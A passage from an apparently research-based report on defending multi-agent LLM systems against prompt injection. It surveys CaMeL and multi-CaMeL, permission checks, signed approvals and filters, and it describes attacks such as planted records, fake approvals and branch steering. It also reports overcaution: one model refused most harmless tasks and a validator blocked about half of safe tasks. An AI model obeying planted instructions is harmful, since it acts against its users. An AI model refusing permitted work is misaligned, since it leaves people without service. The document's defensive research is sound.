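The planted record changes only the notification agent's program, not the programs that the supervisor and the database agent run. The notification agent also works as designed, because a CaMeL planner is supposed to follow its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure boundary laundering. Untrusted data crosses from one agent to another, and the receiving agent treats it as a trusted instruction.

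A policy based on provenance would probably not have stopped the email. The attacker's address reached the notification agent inside its user's request, so the agent's interpreter had no label showing that the address came from a database. A fixed list of permitted recipients would still have blocked the email.

Running CaMeL in each agent stops some attacks. The OMNI-LEAK attack failed in all five trials because the planted text could not make the database agent add a query for the private table after that agent's program was set.

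### Why securing each agent is not enough

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that boundary laundering is a general problem. They describe a system of agents as

M = (A, H, T)

where A is the set of agents, H records which agent can call which, and T is the set of tools. The agents form a tree. The user talks only to the agent at the top, every other agent has exactly one parent, and a parent calls a child in the same way that it calls a tool.

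A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools a system calls and in what order, given the results they return. A system has control-flow integrity if it always follows a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the descriptions of its tools. A single CaMeL agent has this property because its planner receives only trusted information.

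The claim is that a system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data does not have control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it does. The proof needs an expressivity assumption, which says that users can ask for fairly ordinary things:

- For any agent and any of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
- For any two of an agent's tools and any input to the first, some instruction makes the agent call the first with that input and then call the second with an input that depends on the first one's result. The two tools may be the same, and a child agent counts as a tool.

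Because the system has more than one agent, any agent Aᵢ with a tool that returns untrusted data has either a child or a parent.

If Aᵢ has a child Aⱼ, the second part of the assumption implies that some instruction makes Aᵢ call the untrusted tool and then send Aⱼ a message that depends on the result. Aⱼ's planner treats that message as its user's request, so its plan depends on untrusted data. For example, an agent might open a web page and ask its child to act on the page's contents.

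If Aᵢ has a parent Aⱼ, then by the first part, some question makes Aᵢ call the untrusted tool and return the result to Aⱼ. By the second part, some instruction makes Aⱼ ask that question and then send Aᵢ a new message that depends on the answer. Aᵢ's planner then reads untrusted data as a request. In the example system, a user might ask for the name of Mark's manager and then for that manager's department. The supervisor's second question would contain whatever text is in the database's manager field.

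The database agent is then exposed to text it returned itself, so an attacker might make OMNI-LEAK work again with a task that needs two lookups. The five failed trials don't rule this out.

The proof shows that a guarantee is missing, because for some requests a planner will read untrusted text. It does not show that an attack will work, since a good model may ignore that text. The assumption can also be false. If the supervisor could send the database agent only an employee number, no sentence could pass between them and the claim would not apply. Such a system would be safer, but it could not handle the open-ended requests that lead companies to use language models.

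### Multi-CaMeL: separate channels for messages and variables

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose an extension, multi-CaMeL, that changes how a parent calls a child. In place of a single piece of text, the parent sends a message and a set of variables. The message contains the instruction, and the child's planner reads it. The variables contain anything that came from a tool, and the planner doesn't see their contents. For the task about Mark and the payroll office, the supervisor's program might look like this:

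```
answer = database_agent(
    message="Which department does Mark work in?",
    variables={})

messaging_agent(
    message="Email the payroll office the text in 'department'.",
    variables={"department": answer})
```

The messaging agent's planner reads the instruction and writes a program that fetches the variable when it runs. If Mark's record contains an order to email somebody else, that order ends up in the body of the email to payroll, and no planner reads it as a request.

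The supervisor's planner has instructions to use the two channels in this way, but the protection doesn't depend on the planner following them. The interpreter enforces a rule that the message must not depend on any tool's output. In the attack on the applicant data, the supervisor's program inserted the database agent's answer into the message, which would break this rule. The interpreter also keeps each variable's labels when the variable passes to another agent, so a policy could still take account of where a value came from.

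The rule restores control-flow integrity. The top agent's plan depends only on the user's request, so every message in that plan is free of untrusted data. Each child therefore plans from trusted text alone, and so do its own children. Replacing each call with the child's plan, all the way down the tree, gives one large plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information.

### Attack rates on MultiAgentDojo

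To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues converted AgentDojo into a test for teams of agents, MultiAgentDojo. They kept its 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals but divided the tools among two to four sub-agents under a supervisor. For example, the workspace tasks have an email agent, a calendar agent and a drive agent. Pairing every task with every attack goal in its group gives 949 attacked tasks. They ran these with every combination of five models and three arrangements, none of which used security policies.

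| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from putting CaMeL in each agent, which left five attacks with GPT-4.1 and four with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For either model alone, the difference between that count and zero could be chance. The stronger evidence for multi-CaMeL is that all nine attacks were boundary laundering, which its interpreter is built to prevent.

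In one case, a user asked for feedback on the websites of two people, Dora and Eve. Dora's site contained an instruction to send a third person a malicious link. The supervisor quoted the site in its message to the Slack agent, which then sent the link.

The 0.2% average probably understates the risk from an attacker who knows how the system works, because the attack goals come from a benchmark for single agents and were not designed to cross between agents. The same caution applies to the zeros, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a preliminary study, still lists testing CaMeL against attackers who adapt to it as future work.

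The average also hides large differences between models. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, account for nearly all the successful attacks on undefended systems. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without a defense, so neither version of CaMeL could make it measurably safer on this benchmark. Flash Lite's low attack success rate may be due more to limited ability than to caution, since it completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks when it was not under attack.

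### The cost in unfinished tasks

A system completes fewer tasks with either version of CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on MultiAgentDojo without attacks, and on AssetOpsBench, where a supervisor and four sub-agents answer questions about industrial equipment. They removed 29 of the 141 AssetOpsBench tasks because the data they required did not exist. Each cell shows the share of tasks completed with no CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent and with multi-CaMeL, in that order.

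| Model | AssetOpsBench (112 tasks) | MultiAgentDojo (97 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4%, 67.0%, 67.9% | 69.1%, 53.6%, 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5%, 82.1%, 79.5% | 86.6%, 73.2%, 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2%, 64.3%, 48.2% | 78.4%, 38.1%, 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9%, 55.4%, 50.9% | 76.3%, 42.3%, 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3%, 20.5%, 26.8% | 27.8%, 13.4%, 7.2% |

On AssetOpsBench, using CaMeL in each agent lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered them by a further 3.2. The paper's description of this further drop as modest is fair for that benchmark, but on MultiAgentDojo the further drop averages 8.7 points and reaches 15.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

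Stronger models generally lost fewer points, though not consistently. Fable 5 lost 20.5 points on AssetOpsBench with multi-CaMeL, while GPT-5.5 lost 8.0. On MultiAgentDojo, GPT-5.5 lost 20.6 points, or about a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, with no measured reduction in attacks. Any security benefit for that model would have to come from protection against attacks that the benchmark does not include.

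Fable 5's scores on MultiAgentDojo are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues count 52 refusals among the 97 tasks, even with no injection present. Fable 5 completed 67 tasks in the undefended system, so the 52 probably include every task that it refused in at least one arrangement. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version. The researchers suspect that the model associates the benchmark with attacks and becomes cautious. If it also refused many of the attacked tasks, its 1.5% attack rate would partly reflect those refusals.

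Completed tasks are not always done well either. In a multi-CaMeL run that the paper presents as a success, the supervisor's planner had to send Dora and Eve feedback on their websites. It wrote the feedback into its program before any agent had opened the sites, praising Dora's "clean design" and Eve's engaging posts. Dora's page contained only a one-line introduction, her email address and the attacker's text.

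### Attacks that leave the plan intact

Control-flow integrity limits which steps a system can take, but an attacker can still influence the data used in those steps. In the same run, the quarantined model took Dora's email address from her website, and the Slack agent invited that address to the company's workspace. Anyone who could edit the page could have substituted their own address and received the invitation. A security policy could block this, and multi-CaMeL preserves the labels that such a policy needs. However, the tests used no policies, so they did not measure how well policies would work across agents or how many more tasks the system would fail to complete because of them.

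Untrusted data can also determine which branch of the plan the system follows. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Because many websites show a cookie notice, the planner's programs included a step to find and close it. The agent clicked an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice, which took it to the attacker's site. The click was already in the plan, so the system kept its control-flow integrity.

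The harm an attacker can do with a false record depends on the most harmful branch in the supervisor's program. If the program emails payroll when Mark works in Sales and otherwise does nothing, a false record can cause or prevent one harmless email. If the program deletes an account when a record shows that the employee has left, the same attacker can do much more damage by getting a current employee's account deleted.

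### Gaps in the tracking

The argument for multi-CaMeL assumes that the interpreter tracks every way a message can depend on a tool's output, but Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some. In a simplified version of their example, a program first marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the second step doesn't run, so the interpreter doesn't label the mark as depending on the balance. An email sent only to marked customers would then reveal secret information about the balance without a warning from the interpreter.

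Multi-CaMeL builds on the same interpreter, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits this flaw. An attacker would have difficulty exploiting the flaw on purpose, because the planner writes the program without seeing the attacker's text and would have to produce the faulty pattern by accident.

Another fault, which Garby and colleagues mention in a footnote, may matter more here. They note that CaMeL's interpreter treats an untrusted value as trusted once it is inserted into a piece of text. The supervisor's program did this when it put the applicant summary into its message. The multi-CaMeL paper discusses two criticisms from Garby and colleagues, but not this one. Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack in the tests, but a developer who adopts it should check this case directly.

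The other criticism it discusses is that CaMeL's retry loop can leak secrets. When a policy blocks a program, CaMeL tries again, and each failure can reveal one bit of secret information to someone watching. Multi-CaMeL avoids this leak because it doesn't retry failed programs.

### Tasks that need a change of plan

Most of the unfinished tasks failed because the planner had to fix its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary supervisor can call another agent when it learns something unexpected, but a CaMeL supervisor can do so only if its program already contains that call. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a sub-agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the supervisor's program continued as if the answer were right.

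Planners can prepare for surprises by writing more branches, but these multiply quickly. In tests by Foerster and colleagues, an average plan had 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches for AgentDojo, and 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches for operating a computer. About half of each computer-use plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. The researchers also gave the protected version 109 tasks that an unprotected agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed. It completed 28.4% of them with a single plan. The paper's summary reports 57%, which counts a task as complete if any of five plans worked.

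For some requests, untrusted data has to determine the agent's steps. Garby and colleagues built their own agent with stricter tracking, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but an attacker had replaced the file. The payment details were correctly labeled as coming from the file, but the user had asked the agent to rely on that file.

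### Why the guarantee does not cover group chats

The guarantee for multi-CaMeL applies only to trees of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues think it could extend to systems where several supervisors share a sub-agent, as long as the sub-agent starts afresh with each call. If it kept earlier conversations, its planner might read untrusted text from them.

A group chat is harder to protect because no agent acts as another's user, and the shared transcript mixes requests with web pages and database rows. The interpreter would need to separate instructions from data in every post and hide the data from every planner. Then an agent could no longer decide what to do based on what another agent had found, which is much of the reason for using a chat. Microsoft's magentic pattern also depends on using findings this way, because its manager revises the plan when the team stalls.

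Peters-Gill and colleagues leave these designs to future work but suggest the principle that text should never become more trusted merely by passing from one agent to another. A shared transcript could apply part of this principle by keeping a provenance label on every passage. A security policy could check these labels, but they would not prevent a model from obeying a passage it reads.

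## Checking permissions before an agent acts

Permission checks limit what an agent can do after an attacker deceives it, on the assumption that this will sometimes happen. Ordinary software enforces them outside the model, so an attacker can't remove them by persuading the model.

It is realistic to assume that current models can be fooled. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on agents running on 13 leading models, and no model resisted every attack. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, takes a similar view. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the security company Mend, the leaders of OWASP's AI project now tell developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and instead to build the system so that nothing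 important breaks when the model is fooled.

### Limiting each agent to its role

Least privilege means giving each agent only the tools and data its task needs, but developers often give more. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* describes an email summariser that can also delete and send mail, and a database tool that can write when the agent only needs to run queries. A read-only database connection would have stopped the version of OMNI-LEAK that copied private numbers into a public table, even if the model had still tried to copy them.

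Cai and colleagues state the rule formally. For a sub-agent b,

Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

where ρ(b) is the role of b and τ gives the tools and data that the role permits. They propose a registry of what each agent may do, with a separate component that consults it before granting access. The separation matters because a restriction in an agent's system prompt is only more text for the model to weigh. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* likewise advises developers to put authorization in the systems that receive the agent's requests, and to check every request there.

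Role limits are too coarse to stop the email version of OMNI-LEAK, because the two agents leak the data together while each stays within its role.

### Permissions that shrink with each handoff

A tighter limit depends on the task as well as the role. If the user asks the system to email Mark's department to payroll, the task needs permission to read one field and to send one message to one address. Let P(a) be the permissions that agent a holds for this task, including any that it can pass on but not use. When a delegates to b, the system enforces

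P(b) ⊆ P(a) ∩ τ(ρ(b))

The supervisor can pass on the right to email payroll, even though it has no mail tool, but not the right to email a stranger, which it never held. The last agent has no more authority than the task started with, however many handoffs follow.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework* proposes building permission limits into the credentials agents exchange, so that each handoff can narrow an agent's permissions but never widen them. In ServiceNow, by contrast, a recruited agent by default had all the rights of the administrator who had started the job.

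Setting the initial permissions is the difficult part. If the supervisor chooses them after reading Mark's record, text in the record can influence the choice. A program could instead derive them from the user's request before any agent reads outside data, but then, as with CaMeL, it has to set them before it is clear what the task will need.

### Signed approvals for a single task

Some systems have one agent approve an action before another carries it out. If the approval is a sentence such as "the manager has agreed", anyone who can get text into the second agent's context can fake it. A signed approval replaces the sentence with a code that a program can verify. In simplified form,

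code = HMAC(key, task, action, scope, number)

HMAC is a standard function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. The tool recomputes this code and compares it with the original. If somebody has altered the task, the action or its scope (the data it touches), the codes won't match. Each approval also has a different number, which the tool accepts only once, so an attacker can't reuse an old approval.

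RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* lists authentication, which verifies who is communicating, separately from authorization, which determines what they may do. A signature helps with authentication and shows that nobody has changed the message, but it doesn't show that the approval was a good decision. If injected text persuades the approving agent to sign a bad approval, the signature will still be valid.

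HMAC uses the same key to make and check codes, so any component that can check an approval can forge one. Public-key signatures avoid this by using separate keys for signing and checking, but they don't help if an attacker has deceived the agent that signs.

### One forged approval in the example system

Suppose the developer adds an approving agent to the example system, and a user with access to private data asks the system to email payroll the name of Mark's department. An attacker has planted a claim in Mark's record that the personnel director has approved sending everyone's social security numbers to an outside auditor. The controls below apply in order, and each step assumes that the earlier ones were missing or failed.

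1. **Role limits.** The database agent may read the private table for this user and the messaging agent may send email, so the request passes.
2. **Task permissions.** The database agent holds permission to read Mark's department only, and the database refuses the query for the private table. The messaging agent's permission covers payroll's address only.
3. **Signed approval.** The claim in the record carries no valid code, so the mail tool rejects it. But if the claim deceives the approving agent into signing, the tool accepts the code.
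4. **Policy check.** The mail tool compares the action with rules that people wrote in advance. One rule forbids sending social security numbers outside the company, so the tool refuses despite the valid signature.
5. **Sandbox.** If an agent can run code, it might try to contact a mail server directly and avoid the tool. A sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted files and network access, blocks the connection.
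6. **Human confirmation.** The tool shows the user the outside address and the list of numbers. The user asked for a message to payroll and can refuse.

Unlike the approving agent, the policy check receives only the proposed action and the data involved, not the record or anyone's argument for an exception. Sandboxing protects the check from being bypassed, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts sandboxing among the established controls available to companies deploying agents. OWASP recommends building human approval into the tool that performs the action, so that an agent cannot skip it.

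### A compromised validator, with and without the checks

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested signed approvals and a policy check together in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. Their system, built with LangGraph, has a supervisor, a researcher that retrieves documents, a validator that approves or rejects the task, and an executor that carries it out. The executor could make real changes to a database holding the headers of 1,000 emails from the Enron archive. The team wrote 36 safe and 24 unsafe tasks and ran each with three random seeds, giving 108 safe and 72 unsafe trials per condition.

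In the "memory poisoning" attack, a compromised routine replaced the validator and forged an approval for every task. It had the signing key, so it could produce a valid code. In the "agent hijacking" attack, the validator was a working language model, and the researcher's document contained a fake approval with a confidence score and a claim about its source.

The study separates two outcomes that other tests often merge. The Unsafe Action Rate is the share of unsafe tasks that the executor carried out. The Judgment Bypass Rate is

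JBR = N_b / N_a

where N_a is the number of attacked trials with unsafe tasks and N_b is the number in which the attack bypassed the validator's review.

| Attack | Signature and policy checks | Judgment Bypass Rate | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fake approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
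| Fake approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

Under memory poisoning, the permission checks cut unsafe actions from 100% to 0% without blocking any safe tasks, even though the validator remained compromised throughout.

To find out which check was responsible, Safin and colleagues ran the memory-poisoning attack with each check alone, using one seed and 60 trials per condition. The policy check alone gave the same result as both checks together, while the signature alone gave the same result as no protection. They conclude that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission", and that a system relying on signatures alone gives its privileges to whoever holds the key.

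Signatures may still be useful despite this result. Every attacker in the memory-poisoning tests had the key, and an attacker without it could not have produced a valid code. The study therefore did not measure how much protection a signature adds against a weaker attacker who can only plant a record. Safin and colleagues leave that test to future work.

The striking percentages also follow largely from the design. The validator in the memory-poisoning trials was written to approve everything, so it was certain to be bypassed, and with no checks every unsafe task was certain to run. The policy in the main experiment used the same labels the researchers used to grade the results, so if the program correctly blocked everything marked unsafe, 0% of unsafe tasks would run. The experiment confirms that the software enforced its policy, but it doesn't show that a company could write such a policy.

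Safin and colleagues addressed part of this problem with a second policy that didn't use the labels, only a short list of permitted actions and data. It agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks, and unsafe actions stayed at 0%. However, the same team wrote the tasks and the policy, and the tasks covered only 13 types of action. A company has to write rules for requests it hasn't seen. If its policy wrongly permits 5% of unsafe requests, a compromised validator can get those requests carried out.

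The supervisor was a program rather than a language model. It called the other three components in a fixed order, so the attacks could not redirect it. The researcher and the validator both ran on Gemma 4 31B, and the validator's judgment may differ with other models.

### The Observer and false blocking

The fake approval in a document caused no unsafe actions even with the checks off, because the validator treated it as suspicious. But the validator also treated the whole task as suspicious and blocked about half of the safe actions. The checks can't be credited with the drop from 59.3% to 49.1% in the table, since they only act after the validator has approved something. Safin and colleagues attribute the drop to variation in the model's judgment, and the rates differed widely between seeds.

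An attacker who wanted to disrupt the company could stop half of its legitimate work with a few documents containing obvious fake approvals. The study doesn't report how many safe tasks the validator blocked when the documents were clean, so the attack may not have caused all of the blocking.

To reduce it, the researchers added an Observer, one more call to the same model, between the researcher and validator agents. The Observer deletes any claim that someone has already reviewed or approved the task, or that further oversight is unnecessary, and passes on the rest. It can't approve or block anything, and it doesn't see the policy.

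The Observer reduced the share of safe tasks that were blocked from 49.1% (53 of 108 trials) to 7.4% (8 trials). It removed the fake approval in 97.2% of attacked trials. In a separate test on all 60 tasks, each with a clean and an attacked document, it correctly identified every document and deleted nothing from the clean ones. However, the fake approvals were blatant, and Safin and colleagues warn against applying the figures to an attacker who adapts.

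With the Observer on, the validator also approved 3 of the 72 unsafe tasks, having approved none before. Deleting the fake approval removed the attack, but it also removed the validator's most obvious reason for caution. The policy check blocked all three tasks. These are the only trials in the study where the check stopped a mistake by a working model, so they are better evidence for it than the 72 trials with a simulated validator. With the Observer but no policy check, the system would have raised fewer false alarms but carried out three unsafe actions.

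### Four defences against fourteen attacks

Paul and Nandy tested a wider set of defences on their six-agent system for analysing financial documents. They defined 14 attack routes in four categories, with 50 attack texts for each route, giving 700 attempts per model. The routes start from the user's input, tool outputs, messages between agents, or the supervisor's coordination. Although the original system had warnings in its system prompts, attacks could still lead four of its six agents to act outside their role.

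The four defences are:

- **Message signing.** Each message between agents carries a signature and a record of which agents and tasks contributed to it.
- **Sanitisation.** A program checks the format and length of each message, and a small classifier looks for text that gives orders.
- **Role-limited tools.** The infrastructure refuses any tool call outside the agent's role.
- **Anomaly detection.** A monitor compares the traffic between agents with the expected pattern.

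The table gives attack success rates. The last column averages the categories, weighted by the number of routes in each.

| Defence | User input (3 routes) | Tool outputs (4) | Messages (4) | Supervisor (3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt warnings only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Sanitisation | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
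| Role-limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The paper's headline result is a fall from 31.2% to 4.2% after the defences were added. Its category figures give the same starting figure but a final one of 3.2%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Some of the figures also don't fit the stated number of trials. Four routes with 50 attempts each make 200 attempts, and 1.2% of 200 is 2.4, which isn't a whole number. The reduction is large with either final figure, but the decimals deserve little weight.

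Limiting each agent's tools to its role, a form of least privilege, had the smallest effect of the four defenses, although Paul and Nandy report that it stopped every observed case of an agent gaining extra privileges. It had little effect on the other attacks, presumably because most of them corrupted an answer or misdirected the work without using a forbidden tool.

The result for message signing is harder to explain. According to the paper, signing works because injected instructions cannot forge a signature. But in several of these attacks, a compromised agent writes the hostile message itself, so its signature would be genuine, as in Safin's test. The receiving agents may have used the record of contributors to reject such messages, or the test may have inserted messages that no agent had signed. The paper doesn't give enough detail to determine which, so developers can't count on signing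 alone to cut these attacks by 91%.

Paul and Nandy revised failed attack texts until they got past the warnings in the system prompts, then used the same set against all four defences without adapting it to them. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers may succeed more often, and cite a review in which such attackers beat leading defences more than 85% of the time.

The paper doesn't report how many ordinary tasks the system completed with the defences on. It reports a delay of 225 milliseconds for a job with 15 messages, which few users would notice. The classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless text. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 29% of 15-message jobs would have at least one false alarm.

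Paul and Nandy presented the paper at AIWILD, a workshop at the leading machine-learning conference ICML 2026, as the slides they posted on the conference site show. Workshops generally review papers less strictly than the main conference does, but the paper carries a notice that makes it look like part of the main proceedings.

### Permitted actions with false contents

In the example system, the attacker could change Mark's department from Sales to Finance without planting an instruction. The database agent would read the one field it is allowed to read, the supervisor would order one email to payroll, the approving agent would sign, and the policy would permit the message. Payroll would receive a false statement even though every check passed. The policy in Safin's experiment received only the type of action and the data it touched, so it could not have detected an error in the contents.

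An agent that acts on false information can lose a company money. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* analyses 1,433 winning attacks from a competition that the cloud company ran with the University of California, Berkeley. One kind of attack used a fake approval from a vice-president to deceive an agent that handles expenses. A similar one made a supply agent order 50 times the intended quantity. Requiring signed approvals should stop the first kind, because the attacker doesn't have the vice-president's key. The inflated order is harder to stop, because placing orders is the supply agent's job.

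Developers can add limits on contents to the policy. A rule that no order may exceed twice the usual quantity would block the 50-fold order, but an attacker who knew the rule could still double every order. A department name has no equivalent limit, since Sales and Finance are both valid. Checking it requires a second source that the attacker doesn't control.

### When people stop reading the requests

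Human confirmation should catch some of what a fixed policy misses, such as an order that is permitted but absurd. How well it works depends on how many requests a person receives and what each one shows. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) points out that a job passing through five agents can produce five approval requests for a single user goal. (The paper calls this growth exponential, though its example is linear.) An employee who starts 20 such jobs a day would face 100 requests. At 30 seconds each, they would take 50 minutes, and few people would read the last one as carefully as the first. Attackers can exploit this by timing a dangerous request for a busy period.

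The wording of a request can mislead even a careful reader. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a button labelled "Update customer record" that hides direct changes to a live database. Another button, for scheduling follow-up emails, triggers five tools, one of which queries 50,000 customer records. The problem gets worse with several agents, because each agent's screen may show only its own tools, so that nobody sees the full list.

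Time limits create a different weakness. If the system automatically approves any request that nobody answers within two hours, an attacker can time one to arrive on Friday evening. Nguyen and colleagues recommend denying unanswered requests and requiring more than one approver for risky requests. These precautions are sensible, but the researchers identified the threats by having a language model generate about 1,700 candidates for an expert to review, and they didn't measure how often people approve bad requests.

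A company could ask for confirmation less often by letting the policy check settle routine actions and asking only about those that send data outside the company, spend money or change permissions. If one request in 20 still needed confirmation, the same employee would see five a day. Fewer requests would not answer Cai and colleagues' objection that human checks move responsibility for security to users who may know little about it.

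### How this compares with OWASP's guidance

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list of ten risks for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Several match the failures above, including abuse of identity and privileges, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures. Another entry covers confident explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions, so OWASP does not treat human confirmation as a guarantee.

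The guidance goes beyond least privilege to what OWASP calls least agency. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains this as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. In the example system, the messaging agent needs permission to send email but may not need to send it without asking. SC Media reports that the recommended controls also include lists of permitted tools, sandboxes, cryptographic proof of identity, and "kill switches" that quickly revoke the connections of a compromised tool or agent.

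Safin's results support OWASP's older advice to check authorization outside the model, and they suggest treating proof of identity as a supplement to that check. The underlying problem is excessive agency, which means giving a system more power or freedom than it needs. It rose from sixth in the 2025 edition of OWASP's general list of risks for language-model applications to third in the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Prompt injection remains first.

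Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, and OWASP's agentic work came first with 65.3% coverage. That number is probably an average score on their three-point scale, because they also report that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category. By this measure, a company that followed OWASP's list completely would still have to deal with many multi-agent threats on its own.

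## Filters, warnings and communication limits

A permission check can block a forbidden email but can't detect false information from an attacker in a permitted one. Other defences work on the messages agents exchange. Some try to detect hostile messages, while others limit which agents can read a message, whether or not it is hostile.

### Filters between agents

A filter is a program or a second model that reads each message before the next agent does. It can block the message, delete part of it or alert somebody. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends filters that strip invisible text and tags from web data, since an agent can read words that a human visitor cannot see. The Observer, which deleted fake approvals before a validator read them, was a narrow filter built from a language model.

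Paul and Nandy put their sanitisation filter where outside text enters the system and at every boundary between agents. Its classifier adds about 12 milliseconds per message. The filter stopped most attacks through tool outputs but had no effect on attacks through messages between agents.

The second result is surprising because the filter also read those messages, and its length limit was meant to stop one of the attacks, in which an agent sends so much text that another agent's instructions get lost. A possible reason is that messages between agents are supposed to contain requests. "Email payroll that Mark works in Sales" is both an order and a legitimate message, so a classifier trained to distinguish orders from data has little basis for telling it from an attack.

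*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests a layer that paraphrases messages, which would disrupt instructions that depend on exact wording. But paraphrasing can corrupt email addresses, code and numbers, and remove signs of an attack. In the OMNI-LEAK test with mixed models, a weak agent's paraphrase hid the attacker's goal from a strong supervisor.

The easiest defence to add is a warning in each agent's instructions. In *Mind Viruses*, a one-paragraph warning made agents almost immune to self-spreading ideas. Warnings in the system prompts protected Paul and Nandy's system much less. Warnings probably work best when they can describe the attack, as the one in *Mind Viruses* did.

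### How many alerts are real

Suppose a company's agents exchange 1,000 messages a day, one of which is malicious. A filter detects 95% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it produces

true alerts = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

false alerts = 999 × 0.01 = 9.99

The company gets about eleven alerts a day, of which about one is real. Perfect detection would hardly change this, because the ten false alerts would remain. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would make almost half of the alerts real. Paul and Nandy's classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless text, so it would give the company 23 false alerts a day.

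If the filter blocks every message it flags, it will stop about ten harmless messages a day, some of which may be essential to a task. If it sends flagged messages to a person for review instead, eleven a day is manageable, but a company with 100 such systems would get about 1,100 a day. Nguyen and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them.

### Models trained to resist injection

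Developers can also train the model itself, for example by showing it documents with planted instructions and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. This protects every agent that runs on the model and needs no separate filter.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed results from the public competition in which no model resisted every attack. Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking email, and let the attacker write part of something the agent would read. In nearly all scenarios, the attacker had to get the agent to take a specified harmful action. Most also required that the agent's final answer not reveal the attack.

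The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers found a working attack against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. Training a model to resist injections does not guarantee that it will be robust either. They tested Meta's SecAlign-70B, which was trained this way, but it belongs to a group of openly available models that they describe as generally less robust.

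The researchers call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability to a single message, because attackers could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. But the rates also count the failed attempts before each working attack. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same models, those against the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time. The 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5 therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to find a working attack. An attacker who develops a text in advance and then plants it could succeed far more often.

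The competition tested single agents, and newer models have since replaced most of the models it used. In a rerun of 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model clearly resists old attacks better, but attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more often than a fixed set of attacks would suggest. Gray Swan, the company that runs the competition, has therefore made it a recurring event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in production.

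### When filters miss the same attacks

If three filters each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

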